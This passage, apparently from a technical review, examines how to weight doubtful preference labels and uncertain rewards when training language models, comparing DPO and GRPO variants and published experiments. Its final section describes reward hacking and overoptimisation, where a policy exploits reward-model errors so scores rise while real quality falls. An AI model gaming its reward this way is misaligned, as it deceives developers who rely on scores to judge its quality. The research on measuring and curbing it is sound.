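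GRPO breaks the equivalence because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so its advantages do not change when the rewards halve. The penalty is then weighed against a reward signal of fixed size, however unsure the judge is. Vojnovic and Yun point out that with $\beta=0.04$, the default in a popular training library, the result may reflect mainly the reward and very little of the reference model. They show that without the division, the reward part of the objective matches that of RLHF. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero, which is reasonable with an exact answer checker. But when the judge is unsure, this removes the only term that could make the overall size of the reward matter.

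In DPO, $\beta$ affects both the size of the first step and how far the policy ends up moving. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* uses a larger $\beta$ for its own method than for ordinary DPO, to restore the push on confident pairs that the factor $2p-1$ weakens.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that the effective $\beta$ in DPO is the KL coefficient divided by the scale of the annotators' noise. This result runs against the intuition behind throttling. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B and the KL coefficient is 0.1. With the standard amount of noise, the optimal policy raises its log-odds of A over B by about 4. With twice as much noise, it should raise them by about 8, because the same majority then implies a larger difference between the answers. A 60% majority therefore justifies a larger change when the disagreement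 comes from random slips than when it comes from careful annotators comparing two similar answers.

The table lists the mechanisms, with graded rewards separate from soft labels. In the formulas, $u$ is the overseer's uncertainty about an answer, $k$ is the size of the penalty for that uncertainty, and $\tau$ is a threshold.

| Mechanism | Formula | Effect on a doubtful example | What can cancel it |
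|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label | push $p-\sigma(d)$ | Pulls the margin to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, from either side | GRPO's division, if a reward model passes the margin on |
| Graded reward | $A_i=r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)$ | Small gap, small push | Dividing by the group's standard deviation |
| Confidence weight | push $(2p-1)(1-\sigma(d))$ | Slows learning but sets no end point | More epochs; if all weights are equal, Adam or dividing by their sum |
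| Pessimism | $r-ku$ | Makes the answer less likely | Subtracting the group mean, if $u$ is the same for every answer |
| Cut-off: discard | weight 0 if $p<\tau$ | No push | A quota that keeps the top 30% however doubtful they are |
| Cut-off: reject | reward 0 if $p<\tau$ | Same reward as a wrong answer | Subtracting the group mean, if every answer falls below $\tau$ |
| Routing | new verdict if $p<\tau$ | Push depends on the new verdict | A second overseer who knows no more than the first |

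## Does statistics say that doubtful feedback should push less?

There is a good statistical reason to let doubtful feedback push less if the doubt comes from random mistakes. Suppose an overseer's true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but chance reverses each verdict with a known probability $\varepsilon$. At margin $d$, the probability of a verdict for A is then

$$P(\text{label A}) = \tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(\sigma(d)-\tfrac12\right)$$

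Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit such a formula, chooses the margins that make the observed labels most probable. At $d=0$, an error-free label pushes with strength 0.5, and a label with error rate $\varepsilon$ pushes with strength $(1-2\varepsilon)/2$, so its weight relative to an error-free label is $1-2\varepsilon$. That weight is 0.2 at an error rate of 40% and zero at 50%. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, get the same weight for DPO when each comparison has its own reliability. If the overseer's confidence is $p=1-\varepsilon$, the weight equals $2p-1$, which Afzali and colleagues use.

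As the chance $\varepsilon$ that a label is reversed rises, the information in the label falls faster than its weight. Random reversals shrink the average signal to $1-2\varepsilon$ of its size but leave the labels as scattered as before. Averaging $n$ labels reduces the scatter only by $\sqrt n$, so the developer needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels to get the same precision. At $\varepsilon=0.4$, it takes 25 labels to match one clean label. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a bound for preference training that grows at this rate, for a simplified class of policies.

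For example, suppose a developer has 100 labels with a 5% error rate and 900 with a 40% error rate, all with the same small margin. Training on all of them equally extracts as much information as 73 clean labels. Discarding the 900 doubtful labels raises this to 81, but keeping them at reduced strength, by weighting every label by $1-2\varepsilon$, raises it to 117.

The weight $1-2\varepsilon$ is accurate only when the margin is near zero. If the error rate is 40% and the model already gives A a 95% chance of being better (a margin of 3), maximum likelihood gives a label for A a weight of 0.32 and a label for B a weight of 0.02. A fixed weight of 0.2 would make the label for B push almost nine times as hard as it would under maximum likelihood. Nearly ignoring labels that contradict the model is sensible if the model is right about the pair, but harmful if it is wrong.

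### Counting the same doubt twice

A developer should apply this discount only once, and a reward may already include it. Suppose a judge declares two answers correct, one with 90% confidence and one with 60%. If "correct" counts as +1 and "incorrect" as −1, multiplying each verdict by $2p-1$ gives 0.8 and 0.2. These are the expected rewards, since an answer with a 90% chance of being correct earns $0.9\times1+0.1\times(-1)=0.8$ on average, and one with a 60% chance earns 0.2. The probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 are the same expected rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

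A learner that receives calibrated probabilities as rewards therefore already gives doubtful verdicts less weight. Multiplying by $2p-1$ again gives weights of 0.64 and 0.04, so the doubtful verdict counts for a sixteenth as much as the confident one instead of a quarter. In the example with 1,000 labels, squaring the weights reduces the information from the equivalent of 117 clean labels to the equivalent of 96.

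Double counting can also teach the model the wrong thing. Suppose the model can answer a type of question cautiously or boldly. A calibrated judge gives every cautious answer a 60% chance of being correct. It gives half the bold answers 90% and the other half 25%, an average of 57.5%. The cautious style is more accurate and has a higher expected reward, 0.20 against 0.15. Weighting by confidence a second time changes the expected rewards to 0.04 for the cautious style and 0.195 for the bold style. Training would then favour the less accurate style because its results are easier to judge.

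Whether a weight is needed also depends on how the developer collects verdicts. A judge that always reports the more likely answer gives the same hard label at 60% confidence as at 99%, so the developer has to add a weight to discount doubtful verdicts. Single verdicts that vary from run to run already average to $2p-1$, so they need no extra weight.

### Why correcting for errors enlarges the push

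Random errors weaken feedback on average even if the developer does nothing. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied a checker that rejects some correct answers and accepts some wrong ones. The average difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks by the factor

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

where $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. If both are $\varepsilon$, $J$ is $1-2\varepsilon$. In their theory, a model still reaches full accuracy if $J$ is positive, only more slowly, and gets worse if $J$ is negative. When they trained a small model to write Python with artificial errors in the rewards, its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of $J$.

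Training budgets are limited, however, so slower learning can still mean a worse model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that at $J=0.3$ Rad and colleagues' model scored 14.6 or 16.0, depending on the type of error, compared with 20.8 with a clean checker. When training includes a KL penalty, errors shrink the reward but not the penalty, and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that training then settles at a lower accuracy.

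A developer who knows the error rate can undo the shrinkage. Chowdhury and colleagues do this with robust DPO, which subtracts some of the loss for the reversed label and divides by $1-2\varepsilon$:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{reported}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At $\varepsilon=0.2$, the coefficients are 1.33 and −0.33. If A is the better answer, 80% of labels favour A and 20% favour B. The average coefficient is then $0.8\times1.33-0.2\times0.33=1$ on the loss for A and $-0.8\times0.33+0.2\times1.33=0$ on the loss for B. On average, the corrected loss therefore equals the loss from clean labels. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) describes the general form of this correction for classifiers.

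Conservative DPO, which trains on soft labels, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) shows that when errors are equally common in both directions, the correction is label smoothing with a negative rate. The table below compares conservative DPO with the correction at $\varepsilon=0.2$, for pairs on which error-free overseers would choose A 90% of the time. Its last column gives the model's probability for A after training on many such labels.

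| Loss | Coefficient on reported label | Coefficient on reversed label | Push at zero margin | Final probability for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 64% |
| Ordinary DPO | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 74% |
| Robust DPO | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.83 | 90% |
| Maximum likelihood with errors in the formula | varies with margin | varies with margin | 0.30 | 90% |

The errors have already pulled the labels from 90% down to 74%, and conservative DPO pulls the model down further, so here it counts the doubt twice. Robust DPO removes this bias, the error that remains however many labels the developer collects. But it increases the variance, which is how much the result depends on which labels happened to be wrong. Its larger push also applies to wrong labels. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) argues that smoothing can generalise better when an item has only one label,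 because the correction makes the model memorise that label even if it is wrong.

Removing the bias from a doubtful label makes it larger, but weighting it for variance then makes it smaller than it was originally. At $\varepsilon=0.4$, removing the bias turns a label of ±1 into ±5, which multiplies its variance by 25. Statisticians combine measurements of different quality by weighting each by one over its variance. Multiplying ±5 by 1/25 gives ±0.2, the same weight that maximum likelihood gave. So labels with different error rates should have relative weights of $1-2\varepsilon$, and any correction for the overall shrinkage should be applied to the total. The last row of the table shows that a small push can still lead to the right final probability.

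In experiments with random errors, robust DPO did better than conservative DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and reversed 40% of the preference labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 with robust DPO, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO. Luo and colleagues reversed 10% to 30% of the labels used to fine-tune a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. In comparisons with a model trained on clean labels, the resulting models won on average 45.3% of the time with robust DPO, 40.7% with ordinary DPO and 36.8% with conservative DPO.

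In Luo and colleagues' experiment, both robust and conservative DPO used the true error rate, which developers seldom know. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of pairs in modern preference datasets have wrong or inconsistent labels. As the assumed error rate rises from 20% to 40%, robust DPO's coefficients go from 1.33 and −0.33 to 3 and −2, so a wrong guess changes the training a lot.

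In reinforcement learning, a correction that assumes the same error rates for every prompt amounts to changing $\beta$. El Mansouri and colleagues used a reward model that accepted 2% of wrong solutions to school mathematics problems and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, so $J$ was 0.588. With Dr. GRPO, the correction in effect divides $\beta$ by 1.7, and it raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. Under ordinary GRPO the rescaling cancels, so they also had to replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would have been without the reward model's errors.

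### Finding the wrong labels

Instead of assuming one error rate for all labels, a developer might try to find the wrong ones. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how well this can work with one annotation per pair. They assume that true preferences follow Bradley–Terry, that the true margin is known, and that the label is either intact or reversed, with equal probability. The best possible test for a reversal is then wrong with probability

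$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

This is 50% at $d=0$, 27% at $d=1$ and 5% at $d=3$. At a margin of zero, an accurate overseer's label is A half the time whether or not it has been reversed, so the label gives no evidence about whether a reversal happened. At a margin of 3, an accurate overseer picks A 95% of the time, so a verdict for B is evidence of a reversal.

Unlike in this idealised problem, developers usually have to estimate the margin, which makes wrong labels harder to find. Reversals may also be much rarer than 50%. If only 10% of labels are reversed, trusting every label means getting 10% of them wrong. A surprising label is then more likely to be a reversal than an honest minority verdict only if the margin is above 2.2, where the model gives the other answer more than a 90% chance. When Luo and colleagues used their method to fine-tune the chat model, it flagged about 30% of the reversed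 labels.

Cao and colleagues estimate the probability that each label is correct from the model's own prediction and the annotator's reliability. If the model gives the reported winner a probability $q$ and the annotator is right with probability $\eta$, their estimate is

$$w = \frac{q\eta}{q\eta+(1-q)(1-\eta)}$$

When $q$ is 0.5, as at the start of training, $w$ equals $\eta$ and every label from that annotator gets the same estimate. Later the model's prediction matters more. Suppose one of two long proofs is sound, but the model gives the unsound one a 95% chance of being better. If an annotator who is right 90% of the time correctly picks the sound proof, $w$ is only 0.32, and the training target moves towards the unsound proof. Cao and colleagues prove that their method can recover annotators' true reliability, but only if the model is perfectly calibrated.

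More annotations help, but they don't always show why overseers disagree. A 60/40 split among many overseers can come from two answers of similar quality and no mistakes, or from one clearly better answer and a 40% error rate. To tell these apart, the developer needs other evidence, such as the same overseers' accuracy on questions with known answers.

### When an uncertain comparison is worth labelling

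Research on active learning, the study of which examples to label next, seems to favour doubtful comparisons. A yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) concludes that developers with a fixed budget should collect more comparisons for pairs near 50%. A pair at 90% needs only a few comparisons before the better option is clear. Under Bradley–Terry, $p(1-p)$ also measures how much an error-free label reveals about the margin, so even comparisons are the most informative.

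This doesn't contradict the case for small weights, because a comparison can be near 50% for two reasons: the answers may be close, or the overseer may make random errors. If the answers are close and the overseer makes no random errors, the information in a label is 0.25. If the overseer also makes errors 40% of the time, it is 0.01. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which studies robots that learn from human comparisons, chooses questions by mutual information, which is the uncertainty about a person's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's goals. A question scores zero if its answer would be a coin toss whatever the person wants.

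The same calculation shows that asking an expert about the two proofs is more informative than asking a second weak judge. If the first judge is 55% sure which proof is sound, 0.99 bits of uncertainty remain, close to the maximum of 1 bit for a yes-or-no question. On average, a second, independent judge of the same ability would remove 0.007 bits, while an expert who is right 98% of the time would remove 0.85.

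A developer can therefore train weakly on a verdict and still pay for another, because the weight depends on the evidence so far and the value of another verdict depends on what the developer could learn from it. For example, the judge's 55% verdict for A should get a weight of 0.10, but if the expert disagreed, the developer would replace that with a weight of 0.95 for B.

The comparisons that teach an overseer most may not be the best ones for training the policy. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generated answers with 30 language models and used several rules to choose which two answers to each prompt an AI judge should compare. One rule chose the pair for which an ensemble's prediction of the outcome was most uncertain. DPO on these pairs raised a model's average benchmark score by 0.016, compared with 0.046 for random pairs and 0.120 to 0.127 for two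 rules designed to pick pairs with large gaps in quality. For training reward models, the uncertain pairs worked about as well as random ones. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that large gaps give DPO a less noisy signal. But they trained on every pair at full strength, so the experiment doesn't show how well the uncertain pairs would have worked with smaller weights.

### Near-ties, hard proofs and divided readers

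The thank-you notes don't fit the model of random errors. The 45 readers in 100 who prefer B are responding to a real near-tie, so $\varepsilon$ is zero and the margin is 0.20. A developer who assumed a 40% error rate would correct the 55% share to 75% and teach the model a preference that hardly exists. A small expected reward is appropriate in this case, and neither another label nor the detection limit matters much.

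The proofs fit it better. With an error rate of 45%, a verdict has a weight of 0.10, and 100 independent verdicts are worth one clean label. But judges who cannot follow the proofs may all prefer the longer proof, and then 100 verdicts repeat the same mistake. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. In one experiment they describe, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A smaller weight slows this kind of learning without changing its direction, and robust DPO would speed it up. This is a reason to consider pessimism instead.

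When readers disagree about length, neither side's labels are errors. If the developer wants to please as many readers as possible, an average reward of 0.10 for the short answer is already correct. Robust DPO would treat the 45 readers who want the long answer as partly mistaken, and Cao and colleagues' method could eventually reverse their labels. More votes would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't narrow it. Asking the user which length they want would be more useful.

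## Do models improve when preference labels are weighted by confidence?

In most published experiments, models trained on confidence-weighted labels score a few points higher than models trained on unweighted ones, but it is less clear that confidence is the reason. Weighting may help because it reduces the influence of wrong labels, but it also favours pairs with an obvious winner and shrinks the effective amount of data. Few of the experiments separate these effects.

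### A small annotator that reports its confidence

Afzali and colleagues ran the most extensive test, using a method they call confidence-weighted preference optimisation (CW-PO) to reduce the need for human labels. They trained a small annotator on 30% of the labelled comparisons in each dataset. This annotator was a reward model with either 125 million parameters (from the OPT family) or 500 million (from the Qwen family). It then picked the better answer in each remaining pair, and they weighted each pick by $2p-1$, where $p$ is the annotator's confidence, calculated from its margin. They trained a larger model, with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters, on the weighted picks.

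The comparisons came from three datasets. In HH-RLHF, people chose the more helpful or more harmless reply. TL;DR has summaries of Reddit posts, and in UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored the answers. The researchers used a separate reward model to score each trained model's answers and those of the model before preference training. The result is the percentage of prompts on which the trained model's answer scored higher, so 50 means no improvement.

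The table shows results for the largest OPT and Qwen models, averaged over the three datasets. All the models were trained on the same pairs, but the labels came from different sources.

| Training loss | Original labels | Unweighted small-model labels | CW-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 66.1 | 66.4 | 68.0 |
| IPO | 66.4 | 65.8 | 69.4 |
| Robust DPO | 64.9 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Average | 65.8 | 65.7 | 69.1 |

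CW-PO scores 3.3 points higher than the original labels and 3.4 points higher than the unweighted ones. Afzali and colleagues report these as relative gains of 5% and 5.2%. The averages are similar with GPT-4 as the judge, at 70.6 for CW-PO, 66.3 for the original labels and 66.0 for the unweighted ones.

CW-PO had the best score in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, dataset and loss. The other three all used DPO, and in each CW-PO was less than a point behind the best score. Training on the original labels scored best on TL;DR with OPT, and training on the unweighted labels scored best on UltraFeedback with OPT and on HH-RLHF with Qwen.

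Afzali and colleagues say the gains diminish as the trained model grows. On HH-RLHF, CW-DPO beat training on unweighted labels by 7.5 points with a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters, by 10.0 at 3 billion and by 3.2 at 7 billion, but did worse by 0.8 points at 14 billion. Gains also shrank on TL;DR with both Qwen and OPT, but not on HH-RLHF with OPT. Larger models start from a higher level, which may leave less room for improvement. These results don't support assuming that much larger models would gain as much.

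Training with CW-DPO on 30% of the human labels reportedly works better than training on all of them. Averaged over four datasets, CW-DPO scored 68.8 for an OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters and 70.6 for a Qwen model with 7 billion, compared with 66.4 and 65.1 for training on every human label. CW-DPO scored lower in one comparison, on HH-RLHF with OPT, with 69.9 against 71.9.

### Why these gains are hard to interpret

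The unweighted labels in the table came from a worse annotator. CW-PO's annotator agreed with the human label on 63% to 69% of pairs. For the baseline, Afzali and colleagues used an earlier method that infers a small model's preference from the probabilities it assigns to the two answers, and that annotator agreed on only 52% to 57%. The 3.4-point difference therefore reflects both better labels and weighting.

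They also report results for the better annotator's labels without weights. Averaged over the helpful pairs, the harmless pairs and both together, the unweighted labels scored 66.7 with the small OPT model and 60.8 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 71.8 and 72.7 for CW-DPO. That would be a larger gain, but the two sets of runs don't seem comparable. On HH-RLHF, the OPT model trained on human labels scores 71.5 in one set and 64.4 in the other, and the Qwen model scores 71.1 and 61.8. These gaps are larger than most of the effects in question. Each score comes from a single training run, and the reported standard deviations describe variation between parts of the test set, not between runs.

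The comparison with human labels is also uneven, because the human labels had no weights. Afzali and colleagues could have weighted people's verdicts by the small annotator's confidence, which would have shown whether the annotator's verdicts or its confidence made the difference. The models also had different starting points, because before preference training they learned to imitate the answers preferred by people in one condition and by the small annotator in the other. If the researchers scored each model against its own starting point, a worse start would make the improvement look larger. Comparing the two trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models directly avoids this problem, and CW-DPO's answers scored higher on more than half the prompts in each of the four datasets.

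A small annotator model that disagrees with people on a third of pairs might still produce better training labels than they do, because fitting it to thousands of their choices averages out some of their mistakes. But the annotator and the reward model used to measure success may also favour the same easily recognised features. In one published example, a user asks how to keep a nature journal. The CW-DPO model gives brief instructions and scores 15.4, while the model before preference training asks what kind of journal the user wants and scores −7.9. Many people would prefer the instructions, but people didn't compare the responses in the experiment.

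It is also unclear how reliable the annotator's confidence is. It sensibly gave a weight of 0.03 to a pair in which both answers were "You're welcome". But it gave a weight of 0.9999 to its preference between two short replies about where to download something, both odd responses to a user who wanted to avoid paying taxes. That weight implies one error in 20,000 such verdicts, yet the human label favoured the other reply. Afzali and colleagues do not compare the weights with how often the annotator is right.

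Weighting helped little when the model wrote new answers during training and the small annotator judged them. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 55.1 on HH-RLHF and 46.2 on TL;DR with weights, compared with 56.3 and 44.1 without them. When a purpose-built reward model judged the answers instead, the Qwen model scored 85.3 and 66.9. Afzali and colleagues attribute the weak results to differences between the new answers and those the annotator was trained on.

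### Keeping only the most confident labels

CW-PO grew out of a simpler experiment, in which Afzali and colleagues trained only on the annotator's most confident labels. Keeping the top 30% raised the average score from 66.7 to 70.0 with the small OPT model and from 60.8 to 66.9 with the 7-billion Qwen model. The annotator was the same throughout, so this is better evidence that selecting by confidence helps than the comparison in the table. Training on a random 30% would have been a useful control, because five passes over many noisy labels may do more harm than five passes over a few.

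CW-DPO averaged 72.3 across the two models, compared with 68.5 for the top 30% and 67.5 for the top 40%. About half of its lead over the top 30% comes from one result, 70.8 against 58.7 for Qwen on the helpful pairs. In the other five comparisons, the lead averages 2.1 points. The scores for the cut-offs also come from the set of runs with the lower human baseline, so the true difference may be smaller. Weighting still has a practical advantage, because the best cut-off varied between datasets and a developer wouldn't know it in advance.

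The exact formula for the weight seemed to matter. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, $2p-1$ averaged 72.7, $p$ averaged 69.4, the margin capped at 1 averaged 68.4, and a fifth of the margin, with the same cap, averaged 70.1. The weight $p$ still gives near-guesses about half weight, and the capped margin gives full weight to every verdict above 73% confidence. But a fifth of the margin discounts doubtful verdicts more heavily than $2p-1$ does, and it also did worse than $2p-1$. The results therefore don't show that stronger discounting is better, and with one run per formula, some of the differences may be chance.

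### Confidence from other sources

Cao and colleagues' method, RE-PO, estimates confidence from the trained model's own prediction and each annotator's estimated reliability, rather than from a small reward model's margin. They used it to train two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, under four different losses. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, with a correction for length. Across the eight combinations, RE-PO raised the win rate by 3.4 points on average. Label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount, raised it by only 0.1 points, although it beat RE-PO in two combinations. RE-PO's gain therefore probably doesn't come from softer labels alone.

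RE-PO's largest gain was 7.0 points, from 28.5 to 35.5, for DPO on a Mistral model. That gain depended on an initial guess that 90% of the labels were right. Initial guesses of 55%, 75% and 99% gave scores between 30.9 and 31.4, a gain of 2 to 3 points. In these runs, RE-PO treated all the labels as coming from one annotator. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified human annotators, it raised the win rate from 28.8 to 31.8 for Mistral and from 36.7 to 41.1 for Llama 3.

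Agreement between annotators can also serve as confidence. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) jointly estimate which labels are right and how often each annotator gives the right one. They drop inferred ties and weight the other pairs by how strongly the reliable annotators agree. For a Llama 3 model trained with DPO on MultiPref, this raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 35.6 to 38.3 and the score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 43.7 to 46.6. A Qwen model gained 1.1 points on AlpacaEval and lost 1.1 on Arena-Hard.

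Huang and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately. With the inferred labels but no weights, the Llama model scored 37.5 on AlpacaEval and 45.4 on Arena-Hard. With weights on ordinary majority labels, it scored 35.8 and 42.5. Most of the gain therefore came from the inferred labels, and the weights helped only when added to them.

The weights that worked were also quite mild. Each raw weight is one minus the entropy of the vote. If all the annotators are equally reliable, this gives 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.28 for four to one and 0.03 for three to two. A model trained with these raw weights scored 35.5, no better than ordinary DPO. Huang and colleagues then narrowed the range, so that the same votes got about 0.88, 0.64 and 0.51. Disputed pairs now kept more than half the influence of unanimous ones, and the method beat the inferred labels without weights only after this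 change.

A judge can be quite sure which of two poor answers is better, but Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conformal Feedback Alignment* that such a comparison deserves less weight. They therefore base the weights on the answers instead of the verdict. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that builds a set of answers guaranteed to include a correct one with a chosen probability, such as 80%. An answer enters the set if it is typical enough of what the model writes. Each pair then gets one of three weights, depending on which sets its two answers belong to.

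Across 18 combinations of model, dataset and training method, this raised GPT-4o's scores by 0.3 to 1.6 points out of 100, with an average of 0.9. Chen and colleagues call their results comparable to those of methods that weight by doubt about the verdict. The guarantee covers the set as a whole, so an individual answer in it can still be wrong. Typical answers are also those the model already tends to write, so a model that learns mainly from them may learn little from unusual good ones.

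An older example, *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* (2024), took its soft labels from AI feedback. The method improved on binary labels most clearly where most labels were moderately confident. This is expected, because a pair with a label close to 100% trains almost exactly as it would under ordinary DPO.

### Would shuffled weights work as well?

A developer could test whether confidence weights help by randomly shuffling them among the pairs while keeping the labels unchanged. If the shuffled weights helped as much as the real ones, the confidence would have contributed nothing. Shuffling preserves the effective size of the dataset, which statisticians calculate as $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. For example, if half of 100 pairs have a weight of 0.1 and half have a weight of 0.9, the effective size is about 61 equally weighted pairs, however the weights are assigned.

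None of the main experiments by Afzali, Cao, Huang or Luo and their colleagues includes this test. The table shows what else changed in each comparison.

| Study | Source of confidence | Gain over the baseline | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afzali and colleagues | Small reward model's margin | 3.4 points | A better annotator |
| Cao and colleagues | Model's prediction and annotator's reliability | 3.4 points | Some labels in effect reversed |
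| Huang and colleagues | Agreement among reliable annotators | 2.8 points (Llama, DPO, MultiPref) | New labels and more pairs dropped |
| Chen and colleagues | How typical the answers are | 0.9 points out of 100 | Effective size of the dataset |
| Luo and colleagues | How strongly the model contradicts the label | 13.4 points with flipped labels, 2.8 without | How fast the model learns |

Huang and colleagues' results show how much dropping pairs might matter. Simple majority voting left 12% of the MultiPref pairs as ties, and their method left 29%, so their method trained on about a fifth fewer pairs. When they ran ordinary DPO without the pairs that annotators said they were least confident about, the Arena-Hard score rose by 1.5 points, about half the gain of the full method, but the AlpacaEval score hardly changed. Dropping doubtful pairs may help even when their labels are right, since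 Melikidze and colleagues found that DPO learns better from pairs with a large difference in quality.

Luo and colleagues ran the closest thing to a shuffled control, an experiment that reversed some of the labels in 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons. Their method, reliability-weighted DPO, gives a label less weight when the model being trained strongly contradicts it. With 10%, 20% and 30% of labels reversed, the model trained this way beat the model trained on clean labels 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% of the time, while ordinary DPO's win rate fell from 45.9% to 34.5%. A reward model judged the answers, and each figure is the average of three runs.

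PLC-DPO did about as well as reliability-weighted DPO, averaging 54.0% against 54.1%, even though it didn't target the reversed labels. Between 26% and 51% of reliability-weighted DPO's total correction fell on those labels, compared with the 10% to 30% expected by chance. PLC-DPO's share exactly matched chance. Finding the reversed labels therefore seems to have added little. Randomly shuffling the corrections would be a cleaner test, because PLC-DPO's corrections still depend on the model's margins and may have fallen on errors already in UltraFeedback.

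Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were reversed, with win rates of 52.8% for reliability-weighted DPO and 53.8% for PLC-DPO. Faster learning could explain part of this. Ordinary DPO rose from 37.8% after one pass through the data to 50% after two, so it was still improving when training stopped. Reliability-weighted DPO reached 48.8% after one pass. Labels that contradict a model most strongly oppose the change it is making, so giving them less weight lets it change faster even when they are correct. The models trained this way won more comparisons but agreed less often with held-out human-style labels (63.0% on average, compared with 65.2% for ordinary DPO).

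### Whose judgments lose weight?

All these methods give some people's judgments less influence, which can shift the overall ratings in one direction. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent annotators, the remaining harm ratings were higher, and the majority's harm verdict changed on 18.6% of prompts. Annotators who were more consistent than average rated content about 13 points more harmful, on a scale of 0 to 100, than those who were less consistent than average. A model trained on the filtered ratings would probably refuse more requests. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering produces a better reward model.

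Part of this difference could come from the scale. An annotator counts as inconsistent when two ratings of similar content differ by at least 15 points. Someone who rates everything close to 100 can hardly count as inconsistent, even if they ignore the prompts.

Inconsistency was also too common to blame on a few careless annotators. In one of the two datasets, the typical annotator gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs they rated. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a rewording of it. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation, so filtering by consistency may not exclude any particular group, but it still removes a more lenient view of harm.

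Weighting by agreement carries a different risk, that annotators will lose influence because they have often been in the minority. Suppose one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive, while most others take it to mean informative. That annotator is consistent, so repeating questions would reveal no problem. But Huang and colleagues' method would estimate a low reliability for them because they disagree with the others. On HelpSteer2, a second dataset, the estimated reliabilities ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. If three annotators at the top of that range outvoted two at the bottom, the method would treat a 60% majority as 69%.

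HelpSteer2 has no annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list as a stand-in for the person who gave it. They still found gains and argue that the positions reflect real differences in how people rated. The gains may also have come from a rise in the share of pairs treated as ties, from 12% to 32%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that identities are not reliably available in preference datasets and questions the usual assumption that labels are noisy samples of one stable preference. Giving each person a single reliability score relies on a similar assumption.

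A small annotator's confidence depends on the labels it learned from. When Afzali and colleagues trained theirs on 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness comparisons instead of equal shares, the final model's helpfulness score fell by 3.1 points. They also added to the annotator's training data harmful answers labelled as preferred. As their share rose from 5% to 20%, the final model's harmlessness score fell from 69.3 to 65.1. Without confidence weights, it fell from 70.1 to 62.2, so weighting prevented only part of the damage.

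Giving near-zero weight to the 55 to 45 split between short and long answers leaves the model with whatever answer length it tended to produce before training, which may suit neither group of readers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or down-weighting a response only when the annotator seems to have no real preference. They would rewrite a question that people interpret differently, and represent the differences in training when people want different things. Repeating a small subset of questions would help developers find the annotators without stable preferences, but it can't show whether consistent annotators understood the question the same way.

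## Does lowering uncertain rewards stop a model from exploiting them?

A preference dataset, including the overseer's mistakes, stays the same during training. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy keeps writing new answers, and training makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. Some answers score high because they are good, and others because the reward model overrates them. The more strongly training optimises for high scores, the more overrated answers the policy produces. Researchers call this reward hacking, and call it overoptimisation when the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

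Random errors in the reward model are enough to start exploitation. If a policy writes ten equally good answers, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the top score will be too high by 1.5 on average. With 1,000 answers, that rises to 3.2. If the errors instead have a standard deviation of 0.2 for 900 of the 1,000 answers and 1.5 for the other 100, the top-scoring answer will almost certainly be one of the uncertain 100.

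With a confidence weight, the policy would still learn to favour that answer, but more slowly. Pessimism lowers the answer's score before the scores are compared, so it can remove the answer's lead entirely.

### A score that rises while quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how overoptimisation develops. They couldn't afford as many human judgements as they needed, so they had a reward model with 6 billion parameters label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these. When they optimised a policy against a small model, that model's score kept rising, while the large model's score, which counted as true quality, rose and then fell.

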